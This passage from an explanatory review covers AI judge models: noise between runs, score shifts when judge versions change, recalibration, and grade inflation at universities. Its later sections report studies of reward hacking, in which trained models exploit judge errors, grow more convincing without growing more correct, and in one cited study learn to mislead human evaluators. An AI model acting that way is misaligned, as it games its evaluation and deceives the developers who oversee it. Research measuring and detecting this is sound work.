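where the developer sets T, the temperature. Suppose a judge has to write either a 7 or an 8, and its raw value for the 7 is higher by one. At a temperature of 1 it writes the 7 about 73% of the time, and at 0.5 about 88%. At zero it should always write the 7. In practice, as Chauvin and colleagues explain, the raw values themselves fluctuate slightly, because a provider processes each request together with others and may send it to different machines. If the 7 and the 8 are almost level, this can change the mark.

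Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, for 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict. On about half of the tasks, almost every run gave the same verdict, while on the rest nearly a quarter of the runs differed from the majority. At a temperature of zero, the share of differing verdicts fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. A majority vote over 11 runs matched the majority verdict of all 50 about 95% of the time, compared with 87% for a single run.

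These figures probably overstate the noise in ordinary use, since Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some reversals may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. But *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) also reports a judge that changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at a temperature of zero.

Yagubyan also tested the effect of rewording the prompt by trying the original and a second version with the same meaning on ten of the tasks. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, although with only 20 runs per prompt, some of those changes may have been due to chance.

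Noise matters most for single verdicts, because averaging removes most of it. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the gap between strong and weak models, but about as large as the gap between models ranked next to each other.

In Sunkavalli's data, a judge's scores for the same essay varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 43 points on the 1000-point scale. If these errors are independent, averaging over 977 essays reduces the standard deviation to 43 / √977, or about 1.4 points. One version change in the same data lowered the average score by 133 points, and scoring more essays would not have reduced that drop.

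### Twelve judges and five replacements

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit covered 2,377 essays. These were the 977 Brazilian practice essays and 1,400 English essays from a public collection in which two trained raters had marked each essay. The twelve judges came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, and each gave three scores to every essay it received. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. The project took more than 110,000 model calls and cost about $460.

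On the Brazilian essays, the 219-point gap between the harshest and the most generous judge averages 44 points on each of the five competencies, more than a full step of the marking scale. On the English essays, the two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the judges were spread over 15 to 33% of it. Comparing two people with eleven judges exaggerates the contrast, since a larger group tends to have more extreme members. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters.

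The panel included five pairs of older and newer models, with these results on the Brazilian essays:

| Replacement | Change in average score (of 1000) | Correlation with human scores | Weighted agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | .51 → .51 | .32 → .36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | .51 → .53 | .36 → .25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | .55 → .56 | .36 → .35 |
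| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .47 → .50 | .18 → .33 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 | .50 → .53 | .38 → .38 |

To test whether chance could explain these shifts, Sunkavalli repeatedly swapped the "old" and "new" labels at random on individual essays and recorded the largest average difference among the five pairs each time. All five real shifts were larger than 99% of those chance differences.

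### Why correlation misses severity

In the table, correlation with the human scores never changes by more than .03, and it never falls. A developer who relied on it would see the move to Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a slight improvement, though it lowered the average essay's score by 133 points. The reason lies in the formula for correlation, where x is the judge's score for an essay, y is the human score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages:

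r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

The correlation depends only on how far each score is from its own rater's average, so a uniform change in severity does not affect it. It did change slightly, because Sonnet 4.6 did not lower every essay's score by the same amount.

The last column of the table shows quadratically weighted kappa, which measures agreement. It compares the marks themselves and penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a change in severity can affect it. Agreement changed in four of the five replacements, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which a new version would change its severity while this agreement stayed the same.

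Weighted agreement is an unreliable way to detect score changes. It doesn't show whether a new judge is harsher or more lenient than the old one, and it can stay the same even when one scores above the human average and the other below it. Llama 3.3 scored essays 30 points above the human average and Llama 4 scored them 40 points below, yet both had a weighted agreement of .38. Comparing the two models' average scores on the same essays would have revealed the change.

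### Harsher than people, and moving both ways

Eleven of the twelve judges scored the Brazilian essays below the human average, by between 23 and 189 points. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient one. The human scores for those essays are a weak reference, but trained raters scored the English essays, and all eleven judges that scored those were harsher than the raters on each of the four sets. If AI judges as a group have a bias in how severely they mark essays, it is toward harshness rather than leniency.

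Grade inflation is a change over time, so a judge that is harsh today could still become more lenient with each new version. The five replacements don't show such a trend, since two raised the average score and three lowered it. Successive versions of Claude Sonnet moved the average in both directions.

The direction of the shift can depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much stricter than Sonnet 4.5 on the Brazilian essays but slightly more lenient on the English ones, where its scores averaged 18% of the score range below the human raters' scores, compared with 22% for Sonnet 4.5. Sunkavalli tested the version changes for significance only on the Brazilian essays, so the English difference is merely suggestive. It is still a reason not to assume that a shift measured on one kind of work will apply to another.

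### Three replacements with fixed weights

Sunkavalli accessed all the judges through one online service, so a shift in scores could have come from new weights or from a change in how the service ran the model. Zhang and Yang removed this uncertainty in an October 2026 study by using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and fixing the exact version of each. The old and new judges scored the same research proposals, adapted from machine-learning conference submissions, with the same prompt and settings.

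In the next table, changes in the average are in standard deviations, and a plus sign means the new judge was more lenient. Rank agreement is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The last column shows how well each version's scores agreed with its earlier ones when it scored the proposals again, with the old version listed first.

| Replacement | Change in average score | Pairs of proposals with equal new scores | Rank agreement, old and new | Rank agreement, same version twice |
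|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | +0.33 | 18% | .61 | .70, .68 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | −0.11 | 26% | .51 | .70, .82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | +0.45 | 86% | .18 | .34, .76 |

All three replacements changed the ranking more than a repeat run did, so noise alone can't explain the difference. But Mistral Small 3.1 was already so erratic that noise accounts for a good part of the change in its row.

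The new version of Qwen differed from the old one mostly by a uniform shift in scores. It was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, both on this pool and on a smaller set that Zhang and Yang built from clean, flawed and ordinary proposals.

Gemma 4 was clearly stricter than its predecessor on the smaller set, but on the larger pool the average difference was small enough to be chance. That average combines shifts in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. It also matched the reviewers' ratings of soundness better than any of the other five judges did. A better judge can therefore still produce scores that aren't comparable with the old ones.

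Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A pipeline that selected the top 30% would have replaced 59% of its choices, largely through tie-breaking. The model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones. It failed at turning that assessment into a score. Changing the temperature made no difference, but rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. The same model still distinguished good work from bad on a set of code reviews.

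A newer judge might score differently just because it knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. The scoring gap between versions hardly changed, and irrelevant facts in the same format had at least as much effect. The lists contained little about the proposals' defects, so a full expert briefing might have a larger effect.

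Zhang and Yang rented two further pairs from their providers, and scores moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations on the pool, and with a pass mark of 6 the two versions disagreed on a third of the proposals. DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than its smaller one by 0.42 standard deviations on the smaller set. Together with Sunkavalli's five pairs and Li's one, these five pairs make eleven replacements, of which six raised the average score and five lowered it. The eleven are not a random sample, and Gemma's direction is doubtful, but they don't support the idea that newer judges are generally harsher or generally more lenient.

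### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration converts each score from the new judge into the score the old judge would have given. If every score has shifted by the same amount (a pure origin shift), subtracting that amount reverses the change. Qwen's change was close enough to a pure origin shift that Zhang and Yang could remove most of the difference in its average score this way, but the old and new scores of individual proposals remained almost as far apart as before.

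Converting the new judge's scores to the old judge's scale can correct the average, but it can't recover differences that the new scores no longer contain. Suppose the old judge gave two proposals a 4 and an 8, and the new judge gives both a 7. Converting each 7 to a 6 corrects the average but leaves the two proposals tied. With Mistral Small 3.2, nearly all the proposals are tied in this way.

Correcting the average score can therefore make a useless judge look repaired. A low prediction error is just as misleading here. Zhang and Yang's formulas for predicting the new scores from the old had their smallest errors on Mistral, because its scores hardly varied and so were easy to predict. Before converting scores, a developer has to check how many different items still receive different scores.

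Gemma's case is intermediate. Its scores still distinguish between proposals, but adding a constant can't correct them because Gemma has become stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong work. A formula that rescales the scores could help with that pattern, but it can't restore the original order of two proposals that have switched ranks.

### Replacements that change little

Some replacements appear to make no difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. Each judge was scored on how often it gave the verdict recorded in four existing datasets. Among the Qwen3 judges, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a reliable gain, for example from 46% to 62% correct on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons.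 No step between MiniMax releases made a significant difference.

This does not show that the MiniMax versions are interchangeable. In three of the datasets, the judge picks the better of two answers, so a change in severity that affects both answers equally would not show up. The significance test also misses changes that balance out, because it only checks whether one version was right significantly more often on the items where just one of them was right. If a new release corrects 50 of the old one's mistakes and makes 50 new ones, its accuracy is the same, but 100 verdicts have changed.

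Yang and colleagues call the broader problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". When results change after a replacement, accuracy alone can't show whether the new judge is more capable, has different biases, or both. Reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts, but only 12 to 15% of those from the MiniMax releases. If a test always listed one product first, replacing the weaker judge with a stronger one could change that product's results simply because the new judge is less sensitive to order.

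Repeated voting reduces noise but does not correct a judge's standard or biases, so the judge tends to make the same mistakes each time. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of the tricky comparisons with one vote and 48.2% with five.

Where answers are either right or wrong, a new judge may change very little. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges of the same stored answers to 22 cybersecurity tasks, some with true-or-false questions. The two judges gave the same verdict 99.6% of the time. *MLIRBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about compilers, also uses a judge to score written explanations. Replacing GPT-5.4 Mini with GPT-4.1 as that judge raised the models' scores by 1.2 to 6.7 points out of 100. The top three models kept their order, but a model just below a fixed pass mark could have passed with the same answers.

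### A change of examiner

Replacing a judge model is most like one teacher taking over a course from another at a school. Marks can jump from one year to the next even if neither teacher ever changed their standard, and the new teacher's standard applies to every student in the new class. Replacing a judge likewise causes an abrupt change that affects every item, although, as with Gemma, scores on different items may move by different amounts or in different directions.

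The jump may be larger with a model. The trained raters in Sunkavalli's English data were almost equally severe, while the judge models differed widely. But those raters shared a scoring guide and were trained to apply it, so two ordinary teachers could differ much more. A large examination also divides the scripts among many raters, so replacing one affects only a fraction of the candidates. A single judge model often scores everything, so no other raters' marks dilute the change or expose it. Students also usually know when a teacher is new, but a developer who rents a judge model may not know that the provider has altered it.

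Replacing a judge model is easier to reverse than replacing an examiner, as long as the old version is kept. The stored model can score new work by last year's standard, apart from noise between runs, and can do so thousands of times. A school could ask a retired examiner to mark this year's scripts, but that person's standard may have moved in the meantime.

Judge models often don't stay available. During Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable after scoring the Brazilian essays but before scoring the English ones. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgeArena* that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o, the judge in several well-known benchmarks. Once a judge model is gone, nobody can use it to score new products, even if it scored the earlier ones.

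Open weights protect against changes to the judge model only if the developer keeps a copy and runs it. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that providers were serving to customers. The developer also needs to keep the prompt and settings, since Li's stricter wording moved scores more than a new model did.

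## How scores rise when models learn what the judge rewards

During training, a model can learn to give answers that the judge overrates. This reward hacking can raise scores without any gain in quality, even if the judge, its prompt and its settings stay the same. Teachers and students also adapt to exams and assignments, and education researchers have measured some of the effects.

### Instructors and a common exam

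Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, study introductory calculus at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to instructors at random. All students follow the same syllabus and sit the same exam. The instructors share the marking, with one marking question 1 for every student and another marking question 2, so lenient marking cannot explain why some instructors' students score higher. Students must then take further mathematics and engineering courses that build on calculus, so their later results show how much of it they can use.

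Instructors affected results in both calculus and later courses, but the instructors whose students did well in calculus were generally not the ones whose students did well later. Carrell and West ranked instructors by each effect and found a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings. The instructor with the worst effect on later courses had the seventh-best effect on calculus scores and the sixth-best student evaluations.

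The evidence that high exam scores came at the expense of later learning is weaker than the −0.68 correlation suggests. That figure compares estimates for individual instructors. When Carrell and West estimated the covariance of the two effects directly, the implied correlation was only about −0.15, which they could not distinguish from zero. The safer conclusion is that success in raising exam scores did not carry over to later courses. Instructors saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that less experienced ones may have taught more closely to it, but this is a guess because they did not observe the teaching.

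### Coursework that AI can do

In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) analyzes 507,076 grades from 319 courses at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. He used syllabuses published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to work out what share of each course's tasks involved writing or coding. He then compared grade changes in courses with more and less of this work.

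The share of As rose by an estimated 13 percentage points more in the courses most exposed to AI, those made up entirely of writing and coding, than in courses with neither. These tasks made up 24% of the average course, which implies an extra rise of about 3 points.

Chirikov's results suggest that AI was doing the students' work, although the study had no separate test of what they knew. If grades had risen because AI helped students learn, students should have done better in supervised exams as well. But in courses where homework counted for 30% of the grade or less, the effect was under 2 points, which could be chance. Where homework counted for more, the effect was 16 points larger. Courses with many oral presentations, which AI cannot give for a student, saw no such rise.

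This can happen without instructors becoming more lenient. The same essay may get the same mark as before, but the mark is weaker evidence of what the student can do. A cap on As would not fix this, because AI-written essays could still earn the remaining As. Chirikov says in Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026) that he would not make quotas the main solution, since "if grades stay flat, that does not mean assessment is valid."

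### Reward-model overoptimization

A reward model's score for an answer reflects the answer's quality plus some error. The training algorithm uses only the total, so it reinforces good answers and overrated ones alike. Early in training, much of the increase in reward comes from better answers. As training continues, the language model's answers become less like the ones annotators compared, and the reward model's errors can grow. The reward keeps rising while quality levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

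Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to systematically measure this effect, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these choices. They then optimized a language model to score highly on a proxy and tracked both scores. As optimization continued, the proxy score climbed, but the gold score rose and then fell.

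They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects the initial gain and β how quickly further optimization erodes it. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 when n is 1,000 and 3.2 when n is 60,000. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at a d of 2.5. The best of 1,000 answers would then score about 1.25 and the best of 60,000 only 1.16, because the larger search finds more answers that the proxy overrates.

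Random error alone would not produce the fall in the gold score. If quality and error were independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real, so quality would keep rising with the proxy score.

More data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

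√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL divergence. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of log N. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons therefore raises the maximum gain by about 12%. Allowing more divergence than log M supports adds no achievable gain and risks overoptimization. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely. But since a model stood in for people in both studies, neither measured how much human raters would have disliked the overoptimized answers.

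### Judges with rubrics

For open-ended questions, developers now often have a judge model check each answer against a written rubric. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. Explicit criteria make the reward easier to inspect, but the model being trained can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions, using a weak judge in some runs and a stronger one in others. Three leading models not used in training checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. In the medical runs, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part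 criterion.

A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred its answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored the same answers to a set of hard medical questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%.

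A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between two judges' scores at one moment, but not one score falling while the other rises. Yang, Guo and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. On science questions, when they left out about half of the criteria, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5.

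These studies infer a judge's errors from other judges' disagreement with it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead introduced a known error in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its score without the bonus stalled or fell. Training on health questions raised the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4 when there was no bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 when there was a bonus for self-praise.

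In the other two settings, the model did not exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect the model rarely produced the rewarded feature, so training had little to reinforce. A judge can therefore have a flaw that a model does not learn to exploit, at least for a time.

### Models that judge their own answers

Some developers have the model judge its own answers, which avoids paying for human labels and a separate judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct solution. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely than answers like the rejected ones. After two rounds, the share of its answers that the model accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct had stayed at about 20%.

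The share of answers that a judge accepts is

p = a·t + (1 − a)·f

where a is the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers it accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. In one run, t stayed at about 96% while f rose from 65% to 91%. With a near 20%, that is enough to raise p from about 72% to 92%.

Training a model that judges itself could change its standard as a judge as well as its answers. To separate the two effects, Zhou had the original model judge the trained model's answers. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 89% of the wrong answers, compared with 65% of those written before training. The judge was the same, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. They had also become shorter, so padding doesn't explain the increase.

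This setting was unusually favorable for such a loop. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left room for a large gap between p and a, since the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. When the model could reason normally and got most answers right, the gap was about 9 points. In a repetition with a different model, Gemma, scores inflated in three of five runs.

Self-judging can also work. In *RLSR* (2025), a model that judged its own solutions to integration problems kept getting better at solving them, although about 10% of its judgements were wrong and it gradually accepted more wrong answers. *StraTA* (2026) rewards an agent mainly for the outcome of the task and gives only a small weight to the agent's judgement of its own steps. The accuracy of these self-judgements rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over 50 training steps, according to an independent judge. Self-judging seems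 less risky when the judge is usually right or when an outside result supplies most of the reward.

### Old judges and new models

A judge can become less accurate even if no one trains a model on its scores. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. They trained the judges on answers from older models that solved about a quarter of the problems, then tested them on answers from newer models that solved about 45%. They combined three base models with three training methods, and every judge did worse on the newer answers.

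One explanation is that the newer models' mistakes are harder to spot. Judges trained on the newer answers generally did worse on the older ones, so a mismatch between training and test answers also matters. Retraining judges on newer answers improved their accuracy on those answers in every case.

A loss of accuracy does not by itself raise scores. In these tests the judge had to choose between two answers, so it could not rate both too highly. But the results show that a judge's record on last year's answers may overstate its reliability on this year's, much as an exam marker who knows the common mistakes may miss unfamiliar ones.

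### Six rounds of revision

Models do not always adapt noticeably to a judge. Besides testing judge replacement, Zhang and Yang had a separate model revise 40 research proposals over six rounds, using a judge's feedback each time. For 20 of the proposals, they also had a version revised in general ways without the judge's feedback. They scored the results again, so that a lucky score during revision would not count as progress, and checked them with a judge from another model family.

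The proposals improved by about 0.30 standard deviations. Feedback from the first judge raised scores on the other family's judge by only 0.06 standard deviations more than general revision, a difference that could be chance. Zhang and Yang conclude that any judge-specific effect was smaller than about 0.26. Effects between 0.10 and 0.25 remain possible, and small ones could build up over many more rounds.

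This result does not conflict with the training experiments, because it involved much weaker optimization. The reviser made mild changes to text, and each judge scored without memory of earlier rounds. A training run, by contrast, repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the score. A research team that revises a draft a few times using a judge's comments therefore has less reason to worry than one that trains a model on the judge's scores.

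### Why old items miss the problem

An anchor set cannot show whether new answers exploit the judge's errors, because it contains none of those answers. The last two rows of this table differ only in how people score the new answers.

| What changed | Judge's scores for anchor items | Judge's scores for new answers | Careful human scores for new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge became more lenient | Rise | Rise | Stay the same |
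| The answers became better | Stay the same | Rise | Rise |
| The answers exploit the judge's errors | Stay the same | Rise | Stay the same or fall |

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that was highly accurate on a fixed set of test items. But when it scored new answers from the model it was helping to train, it gave almost identical, very high scores to all the answers in each sampled group. Training with a smaller judge, whose scores still varied, produced the best model in the comparison.

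A second judge can expose the problem if the developer doesn't use its scores in training. If its scores fall while the training judge's rise, the developer has good reason to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a sign that needs no second judge, which is to compare the probability the model assigns to rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in its instructions. In all four of their runs, this measure and the panel's score peaked within 100 training steps of each other.

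Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence, because they can make the same mistakes. In Zhou's experiment, judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers after training. One judge's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and another's from 76% to 92%. Even when three judges from different families had to agree, they accepted 55% of wrong answers. A hidden answer key exposed the errors. Making the judge write its own solution before assessing the answer also exposed them, and cut its acceptance of wrong answers to about 1%. That method works only if the question has a checkable answer and the judge can solve it.

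For other questions, the most direct check is to have people score a fresh sample of answers. The scorers need the time and expertise to verify the answers, because convincing mistakes can fool people too. Zhou cites 2025 work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators. Where possible, a developer can also test whether an answer works when someone uses it, much as later courses at the Air Force Academy tested students' calculus by requiring them to apply it.

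## What is lost when scores bunch at the top

Letter grades and marks out of 10 have an upper limit, unlike a reward model's score, which can keep rising for as long as training continues. When scores on a limited scale rise for long enough, more and more of them reach the top, and unequal work gets equal marks. This compression leaves less information for anyone who has to use the marks to choose between people or answers.

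Easy grading can also change how much students learn, even when it doesn't compress the grades. A teacher who raises every grade by one step, from C to B and from B to A, may keep all the differences between students and still give them less reason to study.

### Harvard's most common grade

According to Claybaugh, As rose from 24% of grades at Harvard College in 2005 to 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. Harvard College's grading subcommittee gives a higher figure, two-thirds As and almost 85% As or A-minuses, apparently because it counts only letter grades. *Harvard gives fewer As after report exposed massive grade inflation* (Bilger, 2026) reports that the share of As fell to 53.4% in fall 2025, after Claybaugh's office urged faculty to grade more strictly. But *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026) shows that the share in philosophy courses rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 62% in 2024–25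 and 66% the year after.

The effect is clearest in honors and prizes. The lowest grade average that qualified for summa cum laude, the highest honors, rose from 3.976 in 2022 to 3.989 in 2025, on a 4-point scale. An A-minus counts as 3.67, so a student with 31 As and one A-minus averages 3.990 and qualifies. A student with 27 As, one A-minus and four pass/fail courses averages 3.988 and does not, though the two records differ only in how many courses were taken for a letter grade.

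The Sophia Freund Prize goes to the summa graduate with the highest average. The 2001 winner was the first undergraduate in nearly twenty years with a perfect average, according to Usher's *Senior Wins Fruend Prize for Perfect 15.0 GPA*. In 2025, 55 graduates tied for the prize, according to KFGO's *When an "A" used to mean something*. That count comes from a radio station, but the subcommittee also describes a sharp increase in winners since 2010, and Harvard's Center for European Studies (2025) credits one of the 2025 winners with "one of the highest" averages in the class.

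### Counting the ties

If p is the share of students with a given grade, the chance that two students picked at random have the same grade is the sum of p² over all the grades. Suppose 60% of students get an A, 25% an A-minus and 15% a B-plus. The chance of a tie is then

0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445

or about 45%. With five equal groups, it is 5 × 0.20², or 20%.

The total share of tied pairs does not show where on the scale the ties are. If 15% of students got an A, 25% an A-minus and 60% a B-plus, 45% of pairs would still tie, but the best students would be much easier to identify. Suppose a committee wants the ten best students in a class of 100, and every A student is better than every student with a lower grade. If there are 60 As, ten A students picked at random would include fewer than two of the ten best on average. With 20 As they would include five, and with 15 As between six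 and seven. Having 60 As would not hinder a committee that only had to decide who passed the course.

Averaging grades over many courses breaks most ties, but not always in favor of the better student. Suppose one student has a 95% chance of an A in each course, another has a 90% chance, and both get an A-minus otherwise. After 32 courses, the stronger student has the higher average about 70% of the time. Ties and a lead for the weaker student each happen about 15% of the time. If the grades come from raw marks that follow bell curves of the same width, each centered on the student's ability, averaging the raw marks would put the stronger student ahead about 93% of the time.

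The subcommittee argues that small differences in grade averages near 4.0 are mostly noise. It doesn't estimate how much is noise, but the example shows how this can happen. Lower down, the averages still work fairly well. When the subcommittee ranked the class of 2025 by grade average and by average percentile rank, the two rankings had a correlation of about 94%. The obvious failure was at the top, where many students tied for first on grade average but had different percentile ranks.

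Percentile rank separates these students because it accounts for the other grades in each course. In a class of 100, an A puts a student at about the 90th percentile if 20 students got one, and at about the 65th if 70 did. But percentile rank cannot separate two A students in the same course unless the instructor supplies more than letters. Many instructors calculate a numerical score before converting it to a letter, so the subcommittee wants them to submit those scores too. According to *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, percentile rank will replace the grade average for honors in fall 2027, when a cap on As also begins.

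People who can't learn enough from grades turn to other evidence. Some Harvard prize committees rely on confidential letters to find out which of the many A students stood out. Admissions deans at law and medical schools told the subcommittee that they now give entrance tests more weight than they would like, and one law school dean called grades "almost useless." The subcommittee gathered these views while arguing for a cap. It also reports that some admissions officers and employers fall back on informal networks, which favor students with connections, so compression may most hurt able students who lack them.

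### Ties in judge ratings

Judge models can produce the same pattern when they rate one answer at a time. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judge models rate pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts. GPT-4 had judged one answer in each pair better than the other. The judge models saw each answer separately, without a reference answer, and rated it ten times on a 1-to-5 scale and ten times on a 1-to-10 scale.

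The better answers usually scored above 8 on the 10-point scale, but two of the strongest judges gave the worse answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look good when a judge has nothing to compare them with. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50% of the time. When most ratings fall between 7 and 9, a random one-point change is enough to reverse many comparisons.

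Girrbach and colleagues report how often each judge rated GPT-4's preferred answer higher, and how often it rated that answer at least as high. The difference between the two figures is the share of ties. The last column below counts half of the ties as correct, as if they had been broken at random.

| Judge | Scale | Agrees with GPT-4 | Ties | Disagrees | Agrees after coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
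| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71% |
| | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 70 billion | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 62% |
| | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% | 61% |
| InternLM 2.5, 20 billion | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51% |
| | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51% |

A scale with more points reduces ties, but this helps only if the judge can tell the answers apart. With ten points instead of five, InternLM gave tied scores half as often, but it broke the former ties no better than chance. Llama broke most of them correctly. A developer who adds points to a scale should check whether the extra distinctions are correct, not just whether the scores are more spread out.

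Some AI judges compress the scale by avoiding high marks instead of bunching scores at the top. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested judges on conversations that people had already rated on five levels. The top two levels held 36.3% of the reference ratings but only 10.8% of one judge's. A cap on high scores would not have helped separate the answers in that test.

### Finer scores from the same judge

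An instructor who converts a numerical score to a letter discards information, and so does a judge model that turns a set of probabilities into one rating. Girrbach and colleagues instead used all of the probabilities to calculate an average rating

S = Σ n · P(n)

where P(n) is the probability that the judge writes the rating n. Suppose that for answer A the probabilities of a 7, 8 and 9 are 10%, 60% and 30%, and for answer B they are 30%, 60% and 10%. The most likely rating is 8 for both, but S is 8.2 for A and 7.8 for B. The same input gives the same S, apart from small fluctuations in the computation, because nothing is drawn at random.

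Girrbach and colleagues tested probability-weighted scores on ten sets of answer pairs. A judge was correct if it gave the higher score to the answer that people or GPT-4 had preferred. Llama's average accuracy rose from 76% with ordinary 10-point ratings to 80% with probability-weighted scores, even though the researchers broke ties in the ordinary ratings at random. The gain was larger when judges ranked 22 models' answers to the same prompt. Llama's rank correlation with GPT-5 mini's ranking rose from .30 to .45.

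The method failed with some judges. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, rank correlation fell from .40 with ordinary ratings to −.15 with probability-weighted scores. Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, did not follow the new prompt. For such judges, Girrbach and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an answer's quality from the judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. The probe raised Qwen3's rank correlation to .46 with the better of two sets of training data. This suggests that the judge's activations contained information about quality that its output probabilities did not reflect.

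Ordinary scores may still be useful alongside probability-based ones. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), a study of how to combine judges' scores, the average rank correlation with the reference was .26 for ordinary scores, .31 for probability-based scores and .37 for both together.

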